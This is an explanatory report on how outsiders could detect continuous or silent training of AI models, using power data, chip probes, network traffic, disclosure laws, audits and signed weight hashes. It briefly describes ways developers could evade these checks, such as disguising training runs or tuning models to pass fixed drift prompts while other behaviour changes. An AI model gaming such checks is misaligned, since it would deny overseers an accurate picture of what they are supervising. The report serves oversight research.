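Google's sleep method, in which a model periodically moves new information into its long-term weights, could make release dates much less useful. Search Engine Journal argues that a model with scheduled consolidation would have no fixed cut-off and that Google would have "no event to announce". The article compares this with Google Search, which Google says it updates thousands of times a year, though it announces only the changes it considers notable. Google could similarly announce a new Gemini version twice a year while letting the model absorb new facts every night.

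Each sleep phase ends with a new set of weights, and Google would know exactly when they entered service, so the claim that there would be nothing to announce goes too far. Google could publish those dates, as OpenAI does for chat-latest. But customers might soon ignore a list with 365 entries a year, and Google would have little reason to name each entry. The article says its prediction would fail if Google published such a list, if a sleep cycle cost as much as a training run, or if no Google announcement within about 18 months mentioned anything like periodic updates between releases.

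If Google did adopt the method, a weekly quiz about recent events would show the cut-off advancing under an unchanged version name. The quiz could miss the effects of dreaming, the stage in which the model trains on text it has written itself. Search Engine Journal infers that dreaming could change a model's answers about a company even if nobody had published anything new about it, and the quiz would not reveal that change.

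## Power use, data centre construction and spending

Training an undisclosed update still requires chips, buildings, electricity and money. Outsiders can find evidence of some of these in satellite images or stock market filings, but they can measure others only with an instrument inside the data centre. Closer access shows more clearly what the chips are doing, but even a probe on a chip's power cable can't show which model the chip is training.

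### Satellite images and permits

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. If a site has 100 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, its halls can't run much more than 200 megawatts of equipment for long. Local permits may list the output of gas turbines and backup generators, and a series of images shows roughly when builders finished each hall. A site's actual power use can be lower than its estimated capacity because operators install spare cooling and may take months to fill a hall with chips.

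Epoch AI uses evidence of this kind to track the largest sites. In September 2026 its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* put Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts. In *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) give 190 to 230 kilowatts for a recent 72-chip Nvidia rack and assume that a whole site uses 1.1 to 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment. On those figures, a 946-megawatt site full of these racks would hold roughly 250,000 to 330,000 chips. For comparison, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips of an older type.

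A site that size is large enough to train a frontier model, but its size doesn't show whether it does, because the same chips can train a model one day and serve customers the next. A satellite image also may not show which company's models are running there. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion, so the chips in a SpaceXAI building might be used for Claude rather than Grok.

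A training run can also span several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. Partly for this reason, they recommend that governments focus on tracking chips and their supply chain, which has few manufacturers, rather than searching for secret data centres.

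Construction dates are also a poor guide to training methods. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but a laboratory that decided today to train its models continuously could start on the chips it already has. New data halls would indicate only that the company expects to need more computing of some kind.

Suppliers' filings can include details that images don't show. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites a July filing in which the data centre company TeraWulf reports a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Filings also have gaps. A deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator.

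### What Anthropic's accounts show

The best public figures on how a laboratory divides its computing come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and has revised it several times since. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. The figures below are for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated those in the last two rows.

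| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving customers, including free users, took at most about 34% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. That is near the bottom of Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computation to answer users. The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two thirds in a year. Continuous training could explain the rise, but so could more frequent releases, larger experiments or heavier use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff.

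Outsiders can't use the accounts to tell these explanations apart because all three activities are listed under research and development. When an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to fix a bug, the computation is the same as for a paying customer, but the cost counts as research. Tom's Hardware notes that the filing also doesn't disclose how Anthropic divides its computing among these uses.

A pause in training would not necessarily reduce a laboratory's reported costs. Anthropic records the expense of computing capacity as the capacity becomes available, whether or not it uses the chips. A laboratory that trained continuously could therefore report the same costs as one that left its training chips idle for a month between models.

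Changes in price make the trend even harder to interpret. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), which covers an amendment of 2 November, gives compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion for the first nine months. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than for the previous two quarters combined. But around $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, so the number of chips in use must have grown more slowly than the spending.

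A live-training loop like Cursor's would probably be hard to see in accounts of this kind, because the model's answers to customers are also its training attempts. The company would presumably record the cost of generating those answers as serving, and only the cost of updating the weights as research. If it generated the same number of attempts in simulation, all the cost would count as research.

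Anthropic's commitments for future years are far larger, though published totals vary. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the October filing. Tom's Hardware adds up the named deals to roughly $800 billion, and CNN Chile reports about $895 billion in purchase and lease contracts in the November amendment. These totals don't show how Anthropic will use the capacity. Forlini also reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, which outsiders could at least link to a single laboratory.

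OpenAI has published nothing comparable. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed the listing until next year.

### Electricity data from the grid

Grid companies record how much power a large site draws, and the pattern over a day gives some clue to whether the site is training models or serving them to users. Mughees and colleagues describe training as a fairly steady load that can keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months. The load from serving rises when users are awake, falls at night and jumps when many of them come online at once. A site whose load hardly changes between noon and 4 am therefore looks more like a training site.

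The daily pattern of a site's power draw is not a useful clue when one operator uses the site for both research and serving customers. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of chips, and customers need 70 megawatts by day and 30 at night. If the operator gives the remaining chips to research, the site draws about 100 megawatts around the clock, although research gets only 30 megawatts at noon. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, so this kind of mixing is likely.

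Hourly data on power use could in principle reveal a pause in training, such as OpenAI's in September. But a company short of capacity would have good reason to use the idle chips to serve customers, so its power use might not fall. A sudden fall can also have causes unrelated to the company's work. In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in the Northern Virginia area caused data centres to disconnect more than 3 gigawatts of load from the grid.

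Faster instruments can identify an unusual site. Mughees and colleagues recount that the utility Dominion Energy investigated an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second that had persisted for months in a part of Northern Virginia full of data centres, and traced it to a single campus. The case shows that grid equipment can locate a rhythmic load among several neighbours. It doesn't show that the campus was training a model, because power converters and their control systems can also produce oscillations. Equipment inside a data centre also smooths some fluctuations before they reach the grid, so the load at the chips may fluctuate even when the utility measures a steady one.

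### The rhythm of training

Training on thousands of chips proceeds in steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data at high power, then exchanges results with the others at lower power. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so power use rises and falls across the whole group at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second.

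In serving, requests arrive at random and differ in length. The software adds new requests to a batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the power fluctuates without settling into one rhythm. Separate groups of machines also have no reason to fluctuate together. If the power of each of *N* chips swings by *a*, the combined swing is about

*N* · *a* for synchronised chips, and √*N* · *a* for independent ones.

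If the power draw of 10,000 chips varies by 250 watts each, the total varies by 2.5 megawatts when the chips are synchronised, but by only about 25 kilowatts when they run independently. Real serving falls between the two, because the chips that jointly run one copy of a large model work in step.

A steady rhythm appears as a narrow peak when software breaks the power record down into frequencies. In practice the peak moves, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step for minutes or hours. Kimpson and colleagues follow the moving peak with a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame they calculate how far each frequency stands out from the typical level, and then look for the path through the frames with the highest score

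*V* = (1/*n*) [ Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) − Σⱼ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ].

Here *n* is the number of frames, *k*ⱼ is the frequency step the path occupies in frame *j*, and *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) is the logarithm of the power there relative to the frame's median. The second sum deducts one point for every step the path moves. Suppose a peak with *L* = 3 lasts for five frames and moves up one step twice. The path that follows it scores (15 − 2)/5 = 2.6. If the peak leaves its original frequency after two frames and nothing replaces it there, a path that stays at that frequency scores only 6/5 = 1.2. Random fluctuations rarely produce a high score, because a slowly moving path can't follow them from frame to frame.

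Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data centres. In half the simulations, one large training run accounted for 90% of the AI load's peak power, and in the other half serving accounted for that share. Small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest in both. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the simulations without a large run would trigger a false alarm. The method detected every large run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those with the greatest drift. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with a moderate drift.

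The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading should average the power over no more than half a second. Averaging weakens a rhythm of frequency *f* by the factor

| sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ) |,

where τ is the averaging time. With one cycle a second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second leaves nothing, because every reading covers exactly one high phase and one low phase. In the simulations, detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging and to 33% with one reading a second. A meter that records a total every 15 minutes for billing is useless for this purpose.

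A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine successive windows, using the multipliers that Stability Monitor uses for served models. They rank each window's score against the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run. A window that outranks all 5,000 has a *p*-value of 1/5,001 and a multiplier of about 35. Two such windows give a product of about 1,250, which exceeds the alarm level of 1,000, so an undisguised run could trigger the alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

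It is unknown how well these rates would hold at a real site. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements, but they had to invent their model of the power used for serving and haven't checked it against recordings. The method also detects a rhythm in power use regardless of its cause. They warn that a company running a large batch of test questions through a model could produce a similar cycle without training anything.

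### Probes on a single chip

Two other studies from 2026 used real measurements, though of one chip at a time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. The probe senses the current's magnetic field, so it doesn't depend on software that the operator controls. They made five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second.

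The 930 recordings covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. The chip ran each model in four ways: answering prompts, ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with LoRA, and training that processes several batches before each weight update. Ten recordings of each model running in each way made up 680 of the total, and the other 250 were of the non-AI workloads.

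A classifier then sorted the recordings in two stages, first by whether the chip was doing AI work and then, if it was, by whether that work was training or inference (running a model without changing its weights). Gargiulo and Kulp tested it only on models that were not in its own training data. It was right 97% of the time. Labelling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time, because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training.

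The weight update was the clearest sign of training. In a training step, the chip runs the model forwards, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so it uses less power than the arithmetic before it, and inference has no such step. Every training recording contained at least one complete update. The classifier worked almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper instrument might be good enough.

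Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach on the same type of chip. The operator declares what the chip will do, a verifier records the current during that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different. This approach doesn't require example recordings of training. Kimpson used a method called an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the set of recordings at random points. An unusual recording is separated from the rest after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.

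The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating answers with a model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson recorded the chip for 23.4 hours in all. On the test day, the chip ran training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes during declared serving. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, typically three seconds after the first training step began. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode started, and he counted these as detections.

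The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The chip generated answers for only 0.475 hours, with no false alarms. By the calculation used earlier for OpenAI's endpoints, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate while the chip is generating answers is ln 20 / 0.475, or 6.3 an hour. The test was too short to show whether a busy data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would have almost no false alarms or far more than inspectors could follow up.

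An alarm from this monitor means the work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did non-AI work, and it also flagged a run that calculated weight changes and then discarded them all. A poor set of reference recordings can make the monitor useless without any warning. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the model of permitted work, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during serving.

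Kimpson also tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp, who had reported 97% accuracy, on his recordings of a chip reading prompts. One misclassified 2.4% of the recordings as training, and the other misclassified all of them. So a classifier that does well on new models in one collection of recordings can still fail on ordinary serving in another.

An operator can lower some of these detection rates by disguising training, but this usually slows the training or reduces how much the model learns. An outsider also can't attach a probe without the operator's consent or a legal right to enter the building.

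### Rollouts look like serving

A better instrument can't distinguish generating a rollout for reinforcement learning from answering a customer, because the computation is the same. In both cases, the chip processes a prompt and produces tokens without changing the model's weights. None of the three studies recorded or simulated reinforcement learning with rollouts, since their training runs only fed existing data to a model.

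Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, of which 80% generate rollouts and 20% update the weights. The split is an assumption, and the real one will vary with the task and the length of the attempts. A perfect detector on every chip would label 8,000 chips as inference and 2,000 as training, although the entire site is training one model. Someone who counted only the chips labelled as training would underestimate the size of the run by a factor of five. The same reading could come from several very different sites:

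| What the company is doing | 8,000 chips | 2,000 chips | A perfect detector's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic release | Serve a frozen model to customers | Train its successor | 80% inference, 20% training |
| Rolling release | Serve the latest checkpoint to customers | Update it from their reactions | 80% inference, 20% training |
| Internal continuous training | Generate rollouts in simulation | Update the weights without a lasting stop | 80% inference, 20% training |
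| A single run with an end date | Generate rollouts in simulation | Update the weights until the run ends | 80% inference, 20% training |

The most plausible form of continuous training at frontier scale is internal, but most of its computation may look like serving a model to the public, which would make it harder for outsiders to detect.

Anthropic's accounts give a sense of how much reinforcement learning could be confused with serving customers across a whole company. If 34% of the computing served customers, and the other 66% went to research that was all reinforcement learning with the same 80/20 split between rollouts and weight updates, the updates would take about 13% of the company's computing. Detectors would put the remaining 87% in one category, although 53 of those 87 percentage points would be rollouts.

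Timing might help to separate rollouts from customers' requests, because rollouts needn't slow down at night and a laboratory can start thousands of them at once. But customers also submit large jobs that can run overnight, and a company's own staff may leave coding agents working until morning. Bulk generation might also be regular enough to look like training at a site meter, as Kimpson and colleagues warn for bulk testing. Rollouts could therefore lead an observer to underestimate or overestimate how much training is taking place.

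Detection also depends on whether the same chips do both rollouts and updates. Some training systems use the same chips for both, with perhaps eight minutes of rollouts followed by two minutes of updates. A probe would detect a burst of training every ten minutes, a pattern that customers would be unlikely to produce. If separate chips do rollouts and updates at the same time, this pattern disappears. The 2,000 chips doing updates still share a rhythm, but the swing at the site meter is only a fifth as large as it would be if all 10,000 took part. The run may still be detectable. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the method found a run that made up only 20% of the load, although the rest was smaller training jobs, not rollouts.

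### Traffic between the chips

Network traffic can distinguish training from answering questions in some cases where power use cannot. Chips that jointly train a large model have to exchange the weight changes they calculate, while a machine that answers questions mainly receives and sends text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent large training runs. Chips could be placed in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but a very slow connection to the outside, which would be enough for text but not for training together with other groups.

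Rollouts fall between the two. The machines that generate them need text and, occasionally, a new copy of the weights. Cursor compresses each of these updates for Composer to a few gigabytes. The figures below assume a model with a trillion weights and are invented, except for the update size.

| What one group of chips exchanges with the outside | Average traffic |
|---|---|
| Serving a frozen model: 50,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each | 0.2 megabytes a second |
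| Rollouts: the same text, plus a 3-gigabyte weight update every ten minutes | 5.2 megabytes a second |
| Shared training: 2 terabytes of weight changes every ten seconds | 200,000 megabytes a second |

A connection too slow for shared training could therefore still be fast enough for rollouts. Monitoring the connection would be more useful than limiting its speed, because regular deliveries of several gigabytes would suggest that the group's weights keep changing, and would be stronger evidence against an ordinary frozen model than any power reading. But the same deliveries would occur whether the group was generating rollouts for an internal model or serving a new checkpoint to customers every ten minutes. Large documents, saved conversations and software updates would also add traffic, and only someone with access to the company's network could measure any of it.

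### What a perfect detector would leave open

A perfect detector at every site would show how many chips were updating weights at each moment. Several weeks with no chips doing so would rule out a continuous training run. Without such a gap, the readings would be equally consistent with one continuous run and with a series of overlapping projects.

The readings also couldn't show whether the training was changing the model offered to the public. Power use depends mainly on the model's size, the software and the amount of work, so swapping in new weights of the same size would leave its pattern almost unchanged. A company could install a new checkpoint every night, and the probes on its serving chips would still record only inference.

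Answering that question requires information about the weights. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the operator had declared. With the right design, it could also check whether a serving machine's weights had changed from one day to the next, without revealing them. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

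## Disclosure, law and inside access

Someone with access to a laboratory's internal records could quickly settle much of the question. Deployment records show when each checkpoint entered service, and training logs show whether training on a model ever stopped. Companies publish little of this information. The law requires them to disclose some more of it, but much of that goes to government offices that keep it confidential.

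### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies make public. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations and the conditions for outside testing. They answered the questions for nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%.

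OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. Two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere and AI21, so those companies could score at most 35. Cohere's 22 points were therefore a slightly larger share of its maximum than OpenAI's 23.

| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Keeps a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
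| Marks safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version behind its safety results | 1 of 9 |
| Discloses which dated version runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that a served model is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

The changelogs cover launches and prices better than changes in behaviour. Only three or four of the nine companies describe how individual versions behave differently (the paper gives both figures). A company could therefore list every launch in its changelog and still leave out hundreds of checkpoints.

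The gap for chatbots matters most here because a consumer app is a likely place for rolling releases. OpenAI's dated entries for chat-latest fill only part of that gap.

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while developers could call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The document doesn't connect these names, so an auditor can't tell which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic was more specific about Claude Opus 4.7, stating that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Customers also have only Anthropic's word that the model answering them is the one it tested.

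One person scored all the companies on the scorecard, and a co-author checked the evidence without scoring them independently. They used only public documents and ordinary developer access, and Meta's service was partly behind a waiting list. A zero means they found no public evidence of a practice. When every company scored zero on a practice, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result. A low score is not evidence of secret training, because a company that never changed its weights could still score badly.

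### Contracts that discourage testing

Outsiders can test a served model, but six of the nine companies have terms that may restrict this. Cohere forbids use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products. Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking and count them as restrictions too, so the figure of six depends partly on their reading of the contracts.

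Companies do enforce such clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A provider could also close the account of a researcher who sends the letter "x" every hour, even though the researcher isn't building a competing product. A break of several weeks could ruin a study of gradual drift.

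Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for tests done in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. In studies of silent updates, testers should give this notice after the test, because a provider that knew which account was the tester's could send it a frozen model while everyone else received new checkpoints.

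### Three triggers for disclosure

They also propose three triggers that would oblige a provider to act. A *capability trigger* would require the provider to repeat its full safety evaluation when a model's benchmark results or refusals change by more than a set amount, or when the model gains a dangerous ability. A *drift trigger* would require the provider to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold. A *component trigger* would require the provider to log, within a fixed period, any change to the system prompt, safety classifiers, search, routing, tools, computing budget per answer or tokenizer.

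The list of components does not include the weights, so a new checkpoint would need an entry only if its effects were large enough, whereas even a small edit to the system prompt would always need one. Under rolling release, the choice of baseline also matters, as it does in statistical tests. Suppose the capability trigger is a two-point gain on a benchmark, and a new checkpoint every five hours gains 0.05 points. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would never trigger a new evaluation, but comparing it with the last reported version would trigger one at the 40th checkpoint. The rule would therefore need to specify the last reported version as the baseline. Adding the weights to the list of components would close the remaining gap by requiring an entry for every new checkpoint, however small its effects.

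The proposal applies most directly to models that companies serve through an API, so it would do little about a model that trains every day for internal use only. Providers could also train their models to keep giving similar answers to the fixed prompts while other behaviour changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving trusted outsiders private ones, but don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

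### When a changed model needs a new report

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have adopted frontier AI laws based on the same template. California's law, the first of the three, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

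A laboratory therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting a long training process into many small ones. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they perform about 8.6 × 10²³ a day, so a model trained on them from scratch would become a frontier model on day 116. The developer's duties can start earlier, because the law also covers companies that have begun training and intend to use that much computing.

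A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. It must follow that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

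A model replaced every five hours would have 1,752 versions a year. If the company's framework counted every version as substantially modified, the company would have to publish a report for each one. If the framework counted only changes that add a dangerous ability, one report a year might be enough. California's attorney general could perhaps challenge an absurd definition, but the law sets no minimum standard for one. A framework that compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor would have the same weakness as a badly designed capability trigger.

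Even 1,752 reports might not reveal how the company trains the model. By law, each report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including any role for outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. Developers need not state in the report whether the weights continue to change or whether users' reactions contribute to training.

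SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A false claim that a model's weights are frozen would break this rule only if it concerned one of those subjects, so a company that broke a promise to keep a snapshot fixed might not violate the law if the change had no effect on catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the wording about substantially modified versions. It requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which may make a vague definition harder to defend. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also leaves the definition to the developer, but requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format. That format could help a regulator track frequent updates if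 the developer had to report them.

### Models used only inside the company

None of the three states requires a transparency report for a model that only the developer's staff use, because deployment means making the model available to a third party. An exception covers third parties who receive a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a laboratory could let outside testers use an unreleased checkpoint without deploying it. An unnamed model on a public voting site might qualify too, although the developer would have to argue that the public was mainly evaluating it.

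The laws require a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A model trained daily could have about 90 versions in that time, but the laws don't require the developer to list them or describe its training schedule.

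| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-risk summaries go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Different reporting schedule | The developer sets a reasonable one | The office must agree | The agency must agree |
| Deadline for most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
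| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |

All three states exempt the internal-risk summaries from their public records laws, so an official might know that a laboratory is training a model continuously while journalists and customers don't. Incident reports must state whether an incident involved internal use, but the states publish only anonymised totals. An internal model that trained for years without a serious incident would not appear in those totals.

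New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers owners, addresses and contact persons, but not training.

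### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, and its Code of Practice adds measures for monitoring models and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change or re-evaluate the model. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative computing threshold for substantial modification, but the threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding system.

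That threshold helps determine when another company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it. If the original provider trains the model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. A model whose checkpoint is replaced every five hours would therefore normally remain the same model in law, and the provider would have to keep its documentation current rather than write a new set each time.

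It is harder to tell whether the Act covers an internal model. Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. A model that only helps staff write reports would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a model that produces training data for a public assistant would, since the assistant might not exist without that model.

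Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can ask a provider for documents and information. If it asked for the date of every weight change behind a named service, the Commission would learn from the answer whether the provider was using rolling release. The public would learn this only if the Commission or the provider published it.

### What employees can report

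Scher and Thiergart, who studied ways to verify international AI agreements, think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including claims about how a company develops its models. Continuous training is a good subject for interviews because an inspector could separately ask five engineers when they last started a new model from an old checkpoint, then compare their answers with the logs.

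California gives special protection to employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the frontier AI law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

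A safety employee could report a company that replaced its model every five hours and ignored its own definition of a substantial modification. They could also report misleading information about the risks of an internal model. But undisclosed training is not itself a violation, and these protections do not cover disclosures to journalists. An engineer who deploys checkpoints and has no safety duties would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The people best placed to recognise continuous training may therefore have the least protection if they disclose it.

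Large developers in California must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill contains much the same protections and adds the state's emergency agency to the list of bodies that can receive reports. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

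### Auditors and embedded evaluators

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework and reporting duties. The audit doesn't depend on an employee coming forward. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits.

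The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. To check whether a company had correctly applied its definition of a substantial modification, an auditor would probably need its list of checkpoints and test results. With 1,752 checkpoints a year, a random sample could be enough. If the company had misclassified 5% of them, a sample of 60 would include at least one misclassified checkpoint with a probability of

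1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

In this audit, the auditor would learn of rolling release almost incidentally. For a model that trains daily inside the company, the auditor would review the framework and the internal-risk summaries but would have less reason to examine each version. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but may first remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material. It could remove the training schedule on those grounds and keep the finding that it had complied.

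Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September 2026 when they pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. A public pledge alone doesn't give these evaluators the access they would need to detect continuous training, or permission to publish what they find. An evaluator who only receives finished models for testing sees a series of frozen copies, much as a customer does, while one who can read the training schedule and deployment logs could distinguish all four possibilities. The permission would need to cover at least a short answer, such as whether the weights behind ChatGPT had changed between two announced versions.

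### Proving which weights are running

A technical proof could reduce the need to trust either the company or its evaluators. The company would start by calculating a hash of the weights and entering it in a public register:

*h* = *H*(θ).

Here *H* is the hash function and θ the weights, which nobody can reconstruct from *h*. An evaluator would test the model with hash *h* and publish the results under that hash. Replicate already identifies the models it hosts by such hashes, and Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that fixed public identities are practical.

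The customer would still need proof that the service was running the registered file. Scher and Thiergart suggest a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only code approved by both sides and hides the data from them. In one possible design, the customer sends a random number with a request. The protected hardware hashes the weights it has loaded, then signs the hash and the random number with a secret key. The customer checks the signature and looks up the hash in the register. Because the random number is new each time, the company can't reuse an old signature.

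If a company replaced its model every five hours, the signed hash would change just as often. An outsider could count the changes exactly, without the uncertainty of a statistical test. The hash would not show how much had changed, because a single altered weight and a month of training would both produce a new hash. The system prompt, the classifiers and any LoRA adapters would need their own entries, or the company could change the model's behaviour without changing the main hash.

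Customers receive no answers from a model that trains only inside the company, so they would have nothing to check. Regulators could require the same signatures from the internal machines, but they would also have to make sure the company had no other machines. Hardware security is another weakness, because anyone who extracted the secret key could sign a false hash. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, though holding a company to its own public register might require less security.

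### Why companies keep changes private

The three state laws allow developers to withhold information to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Publishing some details could do real harm. An entry announcing a recent change to a particular safety filter would show attackers what to try next. Frequent updates with measured gains could show competitors that a live-training method works, and roughly how fast.

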